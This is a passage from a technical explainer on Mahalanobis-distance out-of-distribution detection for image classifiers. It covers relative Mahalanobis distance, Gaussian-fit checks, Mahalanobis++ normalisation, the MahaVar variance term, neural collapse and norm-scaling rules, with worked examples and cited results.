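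Janiak and colleagues also tested models pretrained on other data and not fine-tuned on ImageNet. RMD improved detection most for these models on NINCO, a near-OOD set. The vision transformers ViT and EVA02, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, sometimes matched or beat their fine-tuned versions when RMD replaced the plain distance. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern on smaller datasets in 2021, so the advantage on models without fine-tuning is the best-supported result for RMD.

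### Fitting and using it without surprises

Both distances must be squared and on the same scale. If an implementation returns square roots, or divides only one of the covariances by N, the difference between the distances is not meaningful.

Any regularisation should also be the same for both covariances. Adding one ridge ε to each keeps their difference equal to B, so the shared directions still cancel. Running Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage separately on the two matrices generally shrinks them by different amounts, which breaks the cancellation. Suppose a shared direction has variance 0.0001, the average variance is about 1 in both matrices, and the shrinkage weights are 0.01 for the class covariance and 0.005 for the background. The two variances become about 0.0101 and 0.0051. An input that deviates by 1 along this direction (a hundred standard deviations) adds 99 to its class distance and 196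 to its background distance. Its RMD falls by 97, and larger deviations lower it further, so more extreme inputs look more in-distribution.

The subtraction also removes much of the upward shift in new inputs' distances when the training set is small. In the earlier example with 512 features, 100 classes and 5,000 training inputs, the distance of held-out inputs to their own class averaged 595 instead of 512. The same Gaussian calculation gives a background distance of 571, so RMD shifts by about 24 instead of 83. That is still more than one standard deviation of the scores for familiar inputs, and the builder needs held-out inputs to set the threshold.

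Before running any OOD test, the builder can estimate whether RMD will reduce the noise by computing

t = tr(Σ̂₀⁻¹ Σ̂) / d.

The quantity t is the average of 1/(1 + bᵢ) over the directions. Under the Gaussian assumptions above, the scores of familiar inputs have variance 2d for the plain distance and 4d(1 − t) for RMD, so RMD is less noisy when t is above one half, which is always true with fewer than d/2 classes. But t doesn't measure the signal in the cancelled directions, so comparing the two scores still requires stand-in anomalies of both kinds, new classes and changed images.

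If RMD does better on new classes and worse on changed images, a detector can use both RMD and the background distance D₀, which is already computed for RMD. The plain score is exactly the sum of the two. An input that differs only in shared directions has an ordinary RMD but a large D₀, so flagging an input when either value is high would catch both new classes and changed images, again with a stricter threshold on each value. None of the comparisons above tested this pair, so it needs checking against the normalised distance, a single score that did as well as RMD or better on most ImageNet models.

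## Checking the Gaussian assumption and normalising the features

On most ImageNet models, scaling every feature vector to length one improved detection more than subtracting the distance to a background Gaussian. Müller and Hein arrived at this scaling by checking how far real features depart from the Gaussians the detector fits. Builders can run the same checks on a new model with little more than its training features and some held-out in-distribution inputs.

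The detector assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A class made of two separate clusters isn't Gaussian, even if its covariance matches that of every other class, and two Gaussian classes have unequal covariances if one is wider than the other.

Ahuja and colleagues, and later Kamoi and Kobayashi, objected that softmax features spread radially. Each class then varies most along its own direction from the origin, which conflicts with the assumption that all classes have the same covariance. In a made-up example with two features, class A has the training vectors (2, 0.2), (2, −0.2), (14, 1.4) and (14, −1.4), and class B has the same vectors with the two features swapped. Class A has a variance of 36 along the first feature and 1 along the second, and class B has the reverse. The shared covariance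 has a variance of 18.5 along both features, which matches neither class.

### Four checks on the features

The builder can start with the feature norms. If the features of class c are Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, their squared norm averages tr Σ + ‖μ_c‖², where tr Σ is the sum of the variances λᵢ along the principal directions. The variance of the squared norm, which Müller and Hein derive, simplifies to

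Σᵢ (2λᵢ² + 4λᵢmᵢ²),

where mᵢ is the coordinate of μ_c along direction i. With 1,024 features of variance 1 and a class mean of squared length 1,024, the norms centre on √2048 = 45.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Nearly all inputs of the class should therefore fall within 4% of √(tr Σ + ‖μ_c‖²).

The band is wider when a few directions hold most of the variance. If ten directions hold all of it in this example, and the class mean lies within them, the standard deviation rises from 0.9 to about 9. Simulation avoids having to guess the band's width. Müller and Hein, for example, drew vectors from the fitted Gaussian of each class and compared their norms with those of the real feature vectors.

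They ran this check on SwinV2-B, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. It classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but its plain Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO. A ViT-B/16 trained with "augreg", a tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation, classifies only 84.5% correctly but has an FPR95 of 31.3%. SwinV2-B's feature norms varied far more than the simulated ones, both between and within classes, and had long tails. The augreg model's norms roughly matched the simulated ones. Three other ViT-B/16 models, trained differently, had widely varying norms.

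The builder next makes quantile plots of the centred features. This involves subtracting the class mean from each training vector, projecting the results onto one direction, dividing them by their standard deviation and sorting them. If the data are Gaussian, plotting the sorted values against the standard normal values at the same ranks gives a straight diagonal line. A heavy upper tail bends the right end of the line upwards. For example, one value in a thousand from a standard normal distribution exceeds 3.09, so an observed value of 5 at that rank lies above the diagonal. SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another vision transformer, had much heavier tails than a Gaussian in all three directions that Müller and Hein plotted. The augreg model stayed close to the diagonal.

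Müller and Hein treat the heavy tails as evidence against Gaussian classes, but unequal covariances can also produce them. If every class is Gaussian along some direction, half with variance 0.5 and half with variance 1.5, the pooled variance is 1 and about 0.055% of the values lie more than four standard deviations from zero, nearly nine times the share for a single Gaussian. To separate the two causes, the builder can plot a few classes one at a time, dividing each class's values by that class's standard deviation. The wide spread of norms within classes suggests that SwinV2-B has both non-Gaussian classes and unequal covariances.

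The third check measures how far each class's variances deviate from the shared ones. With Σ̂_c for the covariance of class c, let

A_c = Σ̂^(−½) Σ̂_c Σ̂^(−½) − I.

For a random direction u of length one in the whitened features, uᵀA_c u is the relative difference between the variance of the class and the shared variance along u. Its average square has a closed form,

E[(uᵀA_c u)²] = (2 tr(A_c²) + (tr A_c)²) / (d(d + 2)),

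where d is the number of features. Müller and Hein average this over all classes. A class with 50% more variance than the shared covariance in every direction has a deviation of 0.25. They measured 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the augreg model.

With many features, the measure mostly reflects differences in overall width. For example, if a class has 50% more variance than the shared covariance in half of 1,024 directions and 50% less in the other half, the trace of A_c is zero and the deviation is only 0.0005. The term 2 tr(A_c²) matters only if a class has most of its whitened variance in a few directions. Since tr A_c equals the average distance of the class's training inputs to their own mean, minus d, the builder can get almost the same information from distances already computed. This involves dividing each class's average distance by d and checking how much the results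 vary across classes.

For Gaussian data, sampling error adds about 2/(N_c − 1) to the deviation, where N_c is the number of training inputs in the class. This term is 0.0015 for a typical ImageNet class of roughly 1,300 images but 0.5 for a class of five, so a large deviation on a very small dataset is weak evidence against the Gaussian assumption.

Differences in width this large can badly damage detection. With 1,024 features and equal covariances, familiar inputs have an average distance of 1,024, and a threshold of about 1,100 accepts 95% of them. If half the classes have 1.5 times the shared variance in every direction and half have 0.5 times, the average distances are 1,536 and 512. The threshold then has to rise to about 1,620 to accept 95% of familiar inputs, and any unfamiliar input with a distance below that is also accepted.

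The last check is a plot of the Mahalanobis score against the feature norm, using held-out familiar inputs and stand-in anomalies. A good detector separates the two groups at every norm. For SwinV2-B, scores rose with the norm, whether or not the inputs came from ImageNet. The same happened with a ConvNeXt and a ViT pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from paired images and text. The augreg model had no such correlation.

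### Why blank images pass as familiar

Müller and Hein tested the effect of the norm directly by multiplying SwinV2-B's features for unfamiliar images by α and leaving those for familiar images unchanged. At α = 2, the detector caught every unfamiliar image. At about 0.5 it accepted all of them, and it still did at α = 0, where their feature vectors are all zero.

The distance from a scaled feature vector αz to the mean of class c explains this:

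D_c(αz) = α² zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2α μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

At α = 0 only the last term, the distance between the origin and the class mean, remains. Familiar inputs have an average distance of d, which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. If the origin is closer than that to at least one class mean, a vector of zeros looks more typical of that class than most of its members do.

Images of a single colour, such as plain black, often have small feature norms because they contain little variation and activate the network weakly. Müller and Hein tried 17 kinds of synthetic image that a detector ought to catch easily, and counted a failure when the detector accepted at least 10% of the images of one kind. SwinV2-B failed on 10 of the 17 kinds, and a CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/16 failed on 14.

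Small norms explain the missed natural images less well, because Müller and Hein also found that NINCO images often have larger feature norms than ImageNet images. Some unfamiliar images do have small norms and low scores. But familiar images with very large norms also get high scores, which raises the threshold and probably accounts for part of SwinV2-B's 58.2%.

### Mahalanobis++

The correction divides each feature vector by its norm, ẑ = z/‖z‖. The detector computes the class means and shared covariance from the scaled training vectors, and scales each new input's feature vector in the same way before measuring its distance. Scaling only the new inputs would put them on a different scale from the class means.

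In the two-feature example, the raw class means are (8, 0) and (0, 8). An input at (3, 3) points in a direction halfway between the two classes, where there are no training data. After scaling, class A's vectors become (0.995, ±0.0995), their mean becomes (0.995, 0), and the shared variance falls to about 0.005 along each feature.

| Input | Raw score | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.2), a training vector of A | 1.95 | 2 |
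| (14, 1.4), a training vector of A | 2.05 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 1.84 | 118 |
| (14, 14) | 12.5 | 118 |
| (60, 6) | 148 | 2 |

The detector on raw features flags (14, 14) as out-of-distribution but ranks (3, 3), which points in the same direction, as more typical than any training vector. Normalising the features lets the detector flag both. It also makes (60, 6) look typical, although its norm is more than four times the largest in the training data.

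Müller and Hein tested Mahalanobis++ on 44 ImageNet networks. It lowered the average FPR95 over five out-of-distribution datasets for 41 of them, and was the best of 16 methods for 30. On NINCO, the average over all networks fell from 53.8% to 42.9%. The best single result was 18.4%, down from 34.6% before scaling, for ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The table gives results for eight base-sized networks, all but ConvNeXt-B pretrained on more than ImageNet, along with the deviation of class variances before and after scaling.

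| Network | Accuracy | Deviation: raw | Deviation: scaled | NINCO FPR95: raw | NINCO FPR95: scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 86.2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 85.1 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| DeiT3-B | 86.7 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 64.6 | 50.5 |
| EVA02-B | 88.7 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7 | 23.8 |
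| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.6 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 84.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3 | 35.7 |

Scaling lowered the deviation for every network except the augreg model, whose features already suited the method. The augreg2 model starts from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint as the augreg model and differs only in the learning rate and augmentations used for fine-tuning. It classifies slightly better but has more than twice the FPR95 on raw features, so changes to fine-tuning alone can make the method perform much worse.

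The familiar images that the detector rejects also suggest that scaling improves the fit. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the raw score of SwinV2-B rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the scaled score rejected images from 728. Rejecting 5% at random would affect about 900 classes, so scaling removes only part of the bias against particular classes.

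Weighting directions by the covariance still matters after the features are scaled to length one. A nearest-neighbour detector that also uses vectors of length one had an average FPR95 of 61.5% on NINCO, much higher than the Mahalanobis method's 42.9%.

On synthetic images, the failures of SwinV2-B and the CLIP-pretrained ViT fell to zero. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved less reliably: ConvNeXt-B went from 16 failures to 15, and DeiT3-B from 14 to 15. Anyone whose camera can fail should test blank frames even after scaling. If a frame's features are all exactly zero, scaling also causes a division by zero, so the code should flag that frame directly.

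### When the feature norm is informative

On average over the five datasets, three networks did worse after scaling. The base and large augreg transformers were each about three points worse, and a ResNet-50's FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Its FPR95 fell on near-OOD images (75.5% to 65.4%) but rose more on far-OOD ones (32.2% to 43.0%). A ResNet-101 had the same pattern, and its far-OOD FPR95 rose from 27.7% to 33.4%. Other networks, such as a small augreg ViT trained only on ImageNet (49.3% to 49.2%), barely changed.

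The norm probably helps these ResNets recognise some far-OOD images. *MahaVar* (2026) supports this for the ResNet architecture with a test of NCI, a detector that compares a feature's direction with the weights of its predicted class. Also treating larger activations as evidence of familiarity lowered NCI's FPR95 from 61.3% to 45.5% on a ResNet-50, but only from 61.7% to 61.6% on Swin-B and from 65.9% to 65.2% on ViT-B.

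Earlier work found that unfamiliar inputs have smaller feature norms than familiar ones, a result Müller and Hein attribute to simple networks and very long training. But in the pretrained networks they examined, unfamiliar natural images often had larger norms than familiar ones, while noise had smaller norms. A detector that treats a large norm as a sign of familiarity will therefore work on some networks and fail on others.

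A separate two-sided limit on the norm avoids having to guess. The builder records the norms of held-out familiar inputs before scaling, then flags any new input whose norm falls outside, for example, the middle 99% of them. This would catch (60, 6) in the example above. The limit would also reject 1% of familiar inputs, so the total false-alarm rate rises unless the distance threshold is loosened. Neither paper tested this combination.

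The benefit of scaling also depends on the model's weights. In *MahaVar*, scaling cut the plain score's average FPR95 on a ResNet-50 from 83.9% to 45.1%, whereas Müller and Hein found that scaling raised it from 49.5%. The two tests used the same five datasets, so the ResNet-50's training recipe or the details of the covariance estimate must differ. On ViT-B, *MahaVar* found almost no change in FPR95 (48.4% to 48.9%).

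### Using the spread of distances across classes

Mahalanobis++ keeps only the smallest distance and discards the others. A familiar input tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the rest, while an unfamiliar input may be about equally far from many. The method in *MahaVar* uses this difference by subtracting a multiple of the variance of the distances across classes:

S(z) = min_c D_c(ẑ) − α · Var_c[D_c(ẑ)],

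where ẑ is the feature vector scaled to length one. Suppose there are four classes, α is 0.05, and a familiar input has distances of 60, 100, 100 and 100. Their variance is 300, so the score is 60 − 15 = 45. An unfamiliar input with distances of 60, 70, 70 and 80 has a variance of 50 and a score of 57.5. Mahalanobis++ would rank the two as equal.

The theory behind the term assumes neural collapse, in which familiar features gather tightly around their class means and the C class means are all a distance K apart. For a familiar input at its class mean, the variance of the ordinary squared distances to the C class means is then (C − 1)K⁴/C². In the example, K² is 40 and C is 4, so the variance is 300. For scaled and centred features, the variance is also proportional to the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the directions spanned by the class means. The new term therefore favours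 inputs whose features lie mostly in those directions.

*MahaVar* includes a proof that familiar inputs have higher variance than unfamiliar ones, but the proof's condition is hard to meet. With 1,000 classes and perfect collapse, it covers only unfamiliar inputs whose cosine similarity with every class mean is below about 0.03 in absolute value. Even a random direction in a 2,048-dimensional feature space would almost always exceed that for at least one class. Measurements give better support. Familiar inputs had, on average, a larger share of their squared length in the class-mean directions in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes.

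The added term lowered the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ from 47.4% to 44.7% and raised its average AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6% across a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B trained on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 82.8% to 83.8%. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, a method that rescales the activations and uses the logits did better, with an FPR95 of 38.3% against 41.3%, but it performed very poorly on the two transformers. The variance alone is a poor score, with an AUROC of 59.9%.

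AUROC rose by 1.2 points on both ResNet-50 (2,048 features) and Swin-B (1,024 features), and by 0.3 points on ViT-B (768 features). This fits the fact that equally spaced means for 1,000 classes need at least 999 dimensions. Three networks are too few to establish as a general rule that the method helps when there are at least as many features as classes.

The weight α has to be tuned on unfamiliar images, and the best values ranged from 0.015 to 0.1. On the ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. The right α also depends on the scale of the distances. Halving every distance halves the first term but quarters the variance, so α has to double. A variant that uses a ratio of the two quantities needs no α and did slightly better on the ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.0%.

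The *MahaVar* code also adds a ridge of 0.001 to the covariance. For feature vectors of length one with 2,048 dimensions, the average variance per dimension is at most 0.0005, so this ridge is at least twice the average and makes the distance nearly Euclidean. That may be why Euclidean distance came close to the Mahalanobis distance in the same tests (an average AUROC of 87.4% against 87.8%, without the variance term). The gain from the variance term may differ with a smaller ridge.

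### Separate covariances and mixtures

A single class rarely has enough training data to estimate its own covariance, which seems the natural remedy when classes have unequal covariances. With 1,300 images per ImageNet class and 1,024 SwinV2-B features, new inputs would lie almost five times as far from their class mean as the training inputs do, by the Gaussian calculation used earlier for small training sets.

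Müller and Hein fitted a Gaussian mixture to features scaled to length one and scored each input by its log-density. The mixture's average FPR95 over the 44 networks was 56.3%, worse than the plain shared-covariance score (42.5%) and Mahalanobis++ (34.9%). They note that mixtures have worked on smaller problems when the network's training is changed to suit them. Shin and Kim found that class covariances can also help when the detector uses them in only a few directions, 16 per class in their case.

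A cheaper repair gives each class a single width s_c, equal to the average distance of its training inputs to their mean divided by d. The class covariance is then s_c Σ̂, and the class with the highest density at z is the one that minimises

D_c(z)/s_c + d ln s_c.

After choosing the class this way, the builder can use D_c(z)/s_c as the score, so that training inputs from wide and narrow classes have the same average score. The second term should be used only to choose the class, because including it in the score would again give familiar inputs from wide classes higher scores than those from narrow ones. This corrects for the differences in width that the deviation measure mostly picks up, but keeps the feature norm. It is untested in these papers, so it needs comparing with Mahalanobis++ on stand-in anomalies.

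### Does the better fit cause the better detection?

Müller and Hein conclude that the Mahalanobis score's failures come from violations of its assumptions, and that scaling works because it corrects those violations. The experiment with α supports part of this argument, since changing only the norms of unfamiliar features took the detector from detecting all unfamiliar inputs to detecting none. It doesn't test the Gaussian fit, though, because the means and covariance stayed the same.

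Across networks, a better Gaussian fit on raw features is not associated with better detection. ConvNeXtV2-B has a deviation of 0.23 and an FPR95 of 30.3% on NINCO, while the augreg2 model has a smaller deviation of 0.14 but an FPR95 of 69.8%. Over the 11 networks for which Müller and Hein list deviations, the correlation between deviation and FPR95 is only 0.16. Without the augreg model it is −0.29, whereas their explanation predicts a positive correlation.

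Changes within a network fit the explanation better. Across the same 11 networks, the drop in deviation after scaling correlates at 0.64 with the drop in FPR95, though this falls to 0.34 without the augreg model. The networks are few and related, and scaling changes the norms, tails and class widths together, so we can't tell from the correlation which change matters.

In theory, too, the classes may not need to be Gaussian. The Mahalanobis score ranks inputs correctly by class density for any family of distributions whose density falls steadily with the distance, including heavy-tailed ones such as the multivariate t, as long as the classes share the same shape and width. Heavy tails still raise the threshold and let more unfamiliar inputs through, but unequal widths distort the ranking as well. Kamoi and Kobayashi's result also suggests that the detector can work without a good fit, since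 it detected images of street numbers well despite an implausible covariance assumption.

The augreg model is the clearest example of detection getting worse while the Gaussian fit stays about the same. Scaling left its deviation at 0.05 and barely changed its quantile plots, but its FPR95 on NINCO rose from 31.3% to 35.7%. Most likely, the norm carried some useful information in that network.

To separate these causes on a particular model, a builder can compare the raw score, the raw score with one width per class, and Mahalanobis++ on the same stand-in anomalies. If adding class widths gives most of the improvement that Mahalanobis++ gives, unequal covariances were the main problem. If only Mahalanobis++ helps, the problem is how the feature norm varies within classes, and a better estimate of the covariance won't fix it.

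## Judging in advance whether a given model suits the detector

The Mahalanobis score can work much better on one classifier's features than on another's, even when the two are equally accurate, as with SwinV2-B and the augreg ViT. The broadest evidence on transformers comes from *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* by Janiak and colleagues, posted in October 2025 and still a preprint in its March 2026 version. They fitted the detector to more than twenty vision transformers, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, and averaged the FPR95 over five OOD datasets. The table shows ten of these networks. "Adjusted scaling" is their normalisation method, explained below.

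| Network | Training | Accuracy | FPR95: plain score | FPR95: scaled to length one | FPR95: adjusted scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 77.1 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 78.5 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 83.6 | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| DeiT3-B | ImageNet | 83.5 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 43.2 |
| DeiT3-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 85.0 | 37.6 | 35.6 | 35.5 |
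| MAE ViT-B | Images without labels, then ImageNet | 83.5 | 43.5 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B | Images with text, then ImageNet | 84.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B | Images with text, ImageNet-12k, then ImageNet | 85.4 | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| EVA02-B | Images without labels | 82.0 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 40.6 |
| EVA02-L | Images without labels, ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | 84.8 | 37.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 |

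Three of the networks classify 83.5% or 83.6% of ImageNet images correctly, but the plain score has an FPR95 of 25.3% on one and about 43% on the other two. Across the 21 networks in the full table, accuracy and the plain score's FPR95 have a correlation of −0.52, so accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in FPR95.

### Pretraining, regularisation and the loss

Pretraining on a larger labelled collection usually helps. It lowered the plain score's FPR95 by 10 points for ViT-B and 6 for DeiT3-B, and adding an ImageNet-12k stage lowered it by 7 for the CLIP model. A plausible reason is that a network trained to separate 21,000 classes has to keep distinctions that it could discard with 1,000. But for EVA02-B, adding an ImageNet-21k stage before ImageNet raised the FPR95 from 37.6% to 40.8%. Fine-tuning on the in-distribution data also helps. The ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k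 had an FPR95 of 53.2% before fine-tuning on ImageNet and 35.7% after it, though RMD narrows that gap.

The training loss and regularisation affect the feature norm, which can dominate the score. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit 4 higher than the other. The cross-entropy loss is 0.018, and doubling the length of the feature vector doubles the gap (ignoring the bias) and cuts the loss to 0.0003. Nothing in the loss stops the vector from growing, so its final length depends on how long training lasts and on penalties such as weight decay. With label smoothing, which replaces the target probabilities 1 and 0 with, say, 0.95 and 0.05, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 and rises beyond it. Because this best gap is the same for every example, label smoothing also tends to pull the features of each class together.

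Augmentation can raise accuracy without helping detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training recipe. The average AUROC rose with accuracy from adversarially trained networks to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images. No detector was best for every recipe.

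### Neural collapse

When training continues long after a classifier fits its training data, the last-layer features tend towards neural collapse, the arrangement of tight, evenly spaced classes that *MahaVar* assumes. Its full definition has four parts:

- The features of each class gather ever more tightly around the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes.
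- Each class's weight vector in the final layer lines up with its class mean.
- The classifier's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The usual measure of the first part compares the shared covariance Σ̂ with the covariance B of the class means:

tr(Σ̂ B⁺) / C,

where B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse and lower values mean more collapse. In the example with class means (0, 0) and (6, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25, B has variance 9 along the first feature and none along the second. The measure is (4/9)/2 = 0.22, and it would be the same if the second feature had a variance of 100. In general it covers only the directions that the class means span, so it says nothing about the hundreds of other directions in which street numbers stood out.

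Collapse can help or hurt the Mahalanobis score. Suppose two classes have means 0 and 10 along one feature, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar input has a value of 5. Its squared distance from either mean is 25. If further training cuts the standard deviation to 0.2 and the input stays at 5, its squared distance rises to 625. But if the training also moves the input to 0.5, its squared distance from the nearer mean falls to 6.25.

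Another problem, noted by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, is that collapse often occurs on the training inputs but not on test inputs. Suppose new in-distribution inputs have the same variance as the training inputs in 500 of 512 directions, but 25 times the variance in the other 12. Their squared distances then average 800 instead of 512, with a standard deviation of 126 instead of 32, and those 12 directions produce 94% of the variance in the scores.

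Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the gap between training and test distances using the 2,048 features of a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, they compared the two sets of distances with Welch's t-statistic, which grows with the difference between two averages. It averaged 40.1 with a separate covariance for each class, 8.8 with a shared covariance, and 8.9 with Euclidean distance, which has no covariance to estimate. Sharing the covariance therefore removed most of the estimation error, and much of the remaining gap probably came from the network packing its training inputs more tightly than new ones.

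In simulations, the gap widened with a robust covariance estimator, which gives less influence to outliers. This happened even with more than five times as many samples as features, the usual condition for using that estimator.

### Does pulling features towards class centres hurt?

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, May 2026) suggests, on thin evidence, that forcing the features of each class into a tighter cluster is harmful. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without centre loss, which penalises the average squared distance between each feature vector and a learned centre for its class. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the ratio of the separation between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5. The table gives accuracy and AUROC.

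| Training | Accuracy | Street numbers | 50 CIFAR-100 classes | Gaussian noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With centre loss | 93.40 | 91.63 | 89.55 | 99.80 | 93.66 |
| Without centre loss | 93.11 | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 |

These AUROCs are for a small network that combines the Mahalanobis distance with the cosine similarity to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the softmax output. Ray computed the distance on features joined from two layers and scaled to length one. He trained the network on CIFAR-10 validation images, 5,000 street-number images and 2,000 noise images. The street-number test images were different but came from the same source. The study doesn't show how centre loss affected the distance itself.

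The difference is also within the variation between training runs. Five runs with centre loss had an average AUROC of 93.37%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points and a best result of 94.48%. Ray ran the version without centre loss only once. If its results vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, about the same as the reported gain of 1.17 points. Removing the street numbers from the small network's training data, which Ray describes as harmful, raised the average in the same set of experiments from 93.66% to 93.77%.

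The measured ratio is evidence against Ray's explanation that centre loss pushes the classes close together, leaving an input between two of them near both. If the separation triples relative to the spread, an input halfway between two classes lies three times as many standard deviations from each, and its squared distance is nine times as large. Centre loss could still harm detection if the network also moves unfamiliar inputs towards the class centres, but Ray did not measure that.

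Harun and colleagues, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarise their experiment, found the opposite. When they controlled the degree of collapse during training, stronger collapse improved OOD detection but made the network generalise less well to changed data. Together, these results support neither rejecting a network because its classes are tight nor adding a loss to tighten them.

### Two properties of the features that predict detection

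Janiak and colleagues settled on two quantities that track FPR95 across models and that a builder can compute without any OOD data.

The local intrinsic dimension estimates in how many directions the data vary around a typical input. For a feature vector z, let r₁, …, r_k be the distances to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The estimate is

m(z) = −1 / [(1/k) Σⱼ ln(rⱼ / r_k)],

averaged over the dataset, with k = 50. If three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is 1.4. If they are at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is 19. In a space with many directions there is far more room near the edge of a ball than near its centre, so nearly all the neighbours are about equally far away.

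The spectral slope s measures how fast the variances λᵢ of the shared covariance fall from largest to smallest. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to ln λᵢ against the rank i. If 768 variances fall from 1 to 0.001 by a constant factor at each step, the slope is −0.009.

Janiak and colleagues report that the product m·|s| strongly predicts FPR95 for the plain distance, the marginal distance and RMD, and that lower values go with better detection. RMD's performance correlated most with properties of the spread within classes, and the marginal distance's performance with the overall spread of the features.

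The reason for the relationship is less clear. One suggested explanation is that detection needs compact classes when the local dimension is low, but can work with looser classes when it is high. Under this explanation, a steep slope means compact classes, so a high product would be better, not a low one. The slope also depends on the number of features. If 1,536 variances fall from 1 to 0.001, the slope is half as steep as when 768 variances fall over the same range. The product is therefore safest for comparing networks with the same number of features.

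A steep fall in the variances can help because unfamiliar inputs may not share the correlations that cause it. Maciejewski and colleagues simulated 2,000 features and unfamiliar inputs shifted by a length of 8. When 1,000 of the features had correlations of 0.5 in the training data but none in the unfamiliar data, the t-statistic between unfamiliar and test distances rose from 95 to 1,278. Most of that came from the correlations, which leave 999 directions with a variance of 0.5. The uncorrelated inputs have a variance of 1 along each of these directions, so each adds 2 to the distance instead of 1. This extra distance totals about 1,000, while the shift adds roughly 64 to 128. If the unfamiliar inputs had kept the same correlations, only the shift would have increased their distance.

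### Adjusting the norm instead of removing it

Scaling every vector to length one weakens the link between feature norm and score, as Müller and Hein showed, but it also discards the norm in networks where it is useful. Janiak and colleagues use a family of scalings,

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β,

which keeps the direction of z and changes its norm from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β). They fit the class means and shared covariance to the scaled features. With β = 0 this is the plain score, and with β = 1 it is Mahalanobis++.

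Because the covariance is refitted, only the ratios between norms matter. For example, a vector with norm 40 is originally four times as long as one with norm 10. This ratio becomes 2 at β = 0.5 and 1 at β = 1. At β = 1.5 it is 1/2, so the originally longer vector is now the shorter one. At β = −0.5 the ratio grows to 8.

The β that gave the lowest FPR95 varied widely between models and between OOD datasets, so Janiak and colleagues choose it from in-distribution data:

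1. Take a held-out part of the training data and a grid of β values between −2 and 2.
2. For each β, scale the features and compute the product P(β) = m(β)·|s(β)|.
3. Average the values of P at the two ends of the grid.
4. Choose the β inside the grid whose P lies farthest from that average, in either direction.
5. If no value inside the grid differs clearly from the average, choose the β with the largest P.

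For example, if P is 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.2 at β = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the average of the two end values is 1.1 and the rule picks β = 1. For most models P rises and then falls as β increases, so the rule picks the β where P is highest, even though detection tended to be better in models with lower P. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a trend across models may not hold within a single model.

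They link the rule to how much the logarithm of the score varies across in-distribution inputs. For each model, they fitted a formula to that variance using m, |s| and the curvature of the variances. Across models, the median rank correlation over the β grid was 0.54, with an interquartile range of 0.67. The link is loose, since a correlation cannot exceed 1 and at least a quarter of the models must therefore have had one of 0.33 or less.

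The gains are small. Averaged over 21 networks, the FPR95 was 40.4% for the plain score, 37.6% with β = 1 and 37.2% with the β the rule chose. Compared with β = 1, the rule did better on 13 networks, tied on two and did worse on six. Using the OOD results to pick the better of β = 0 and β = 1 for each network would give 37.3%, so the rule does about as well without any OOD data.

The rule for setting β is mainly useful for avoiding a bad choice. On the two larger augreg transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k), scaling to length one worsens results by about 3 points, and the rule recovers that loss. On EVA02-L the rule failed, with an FPR95 3.2 points higher than the plain score's. For RMD, the chosen β made little difference (37.3%, against 37.5% with β = 1 and 38.3% without scaling). The tests covered only transformers, so it is unknown whether the rule would keep the norm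 in the ResNets where the norm helps far-OOD detection.

### When another detector suits the features better

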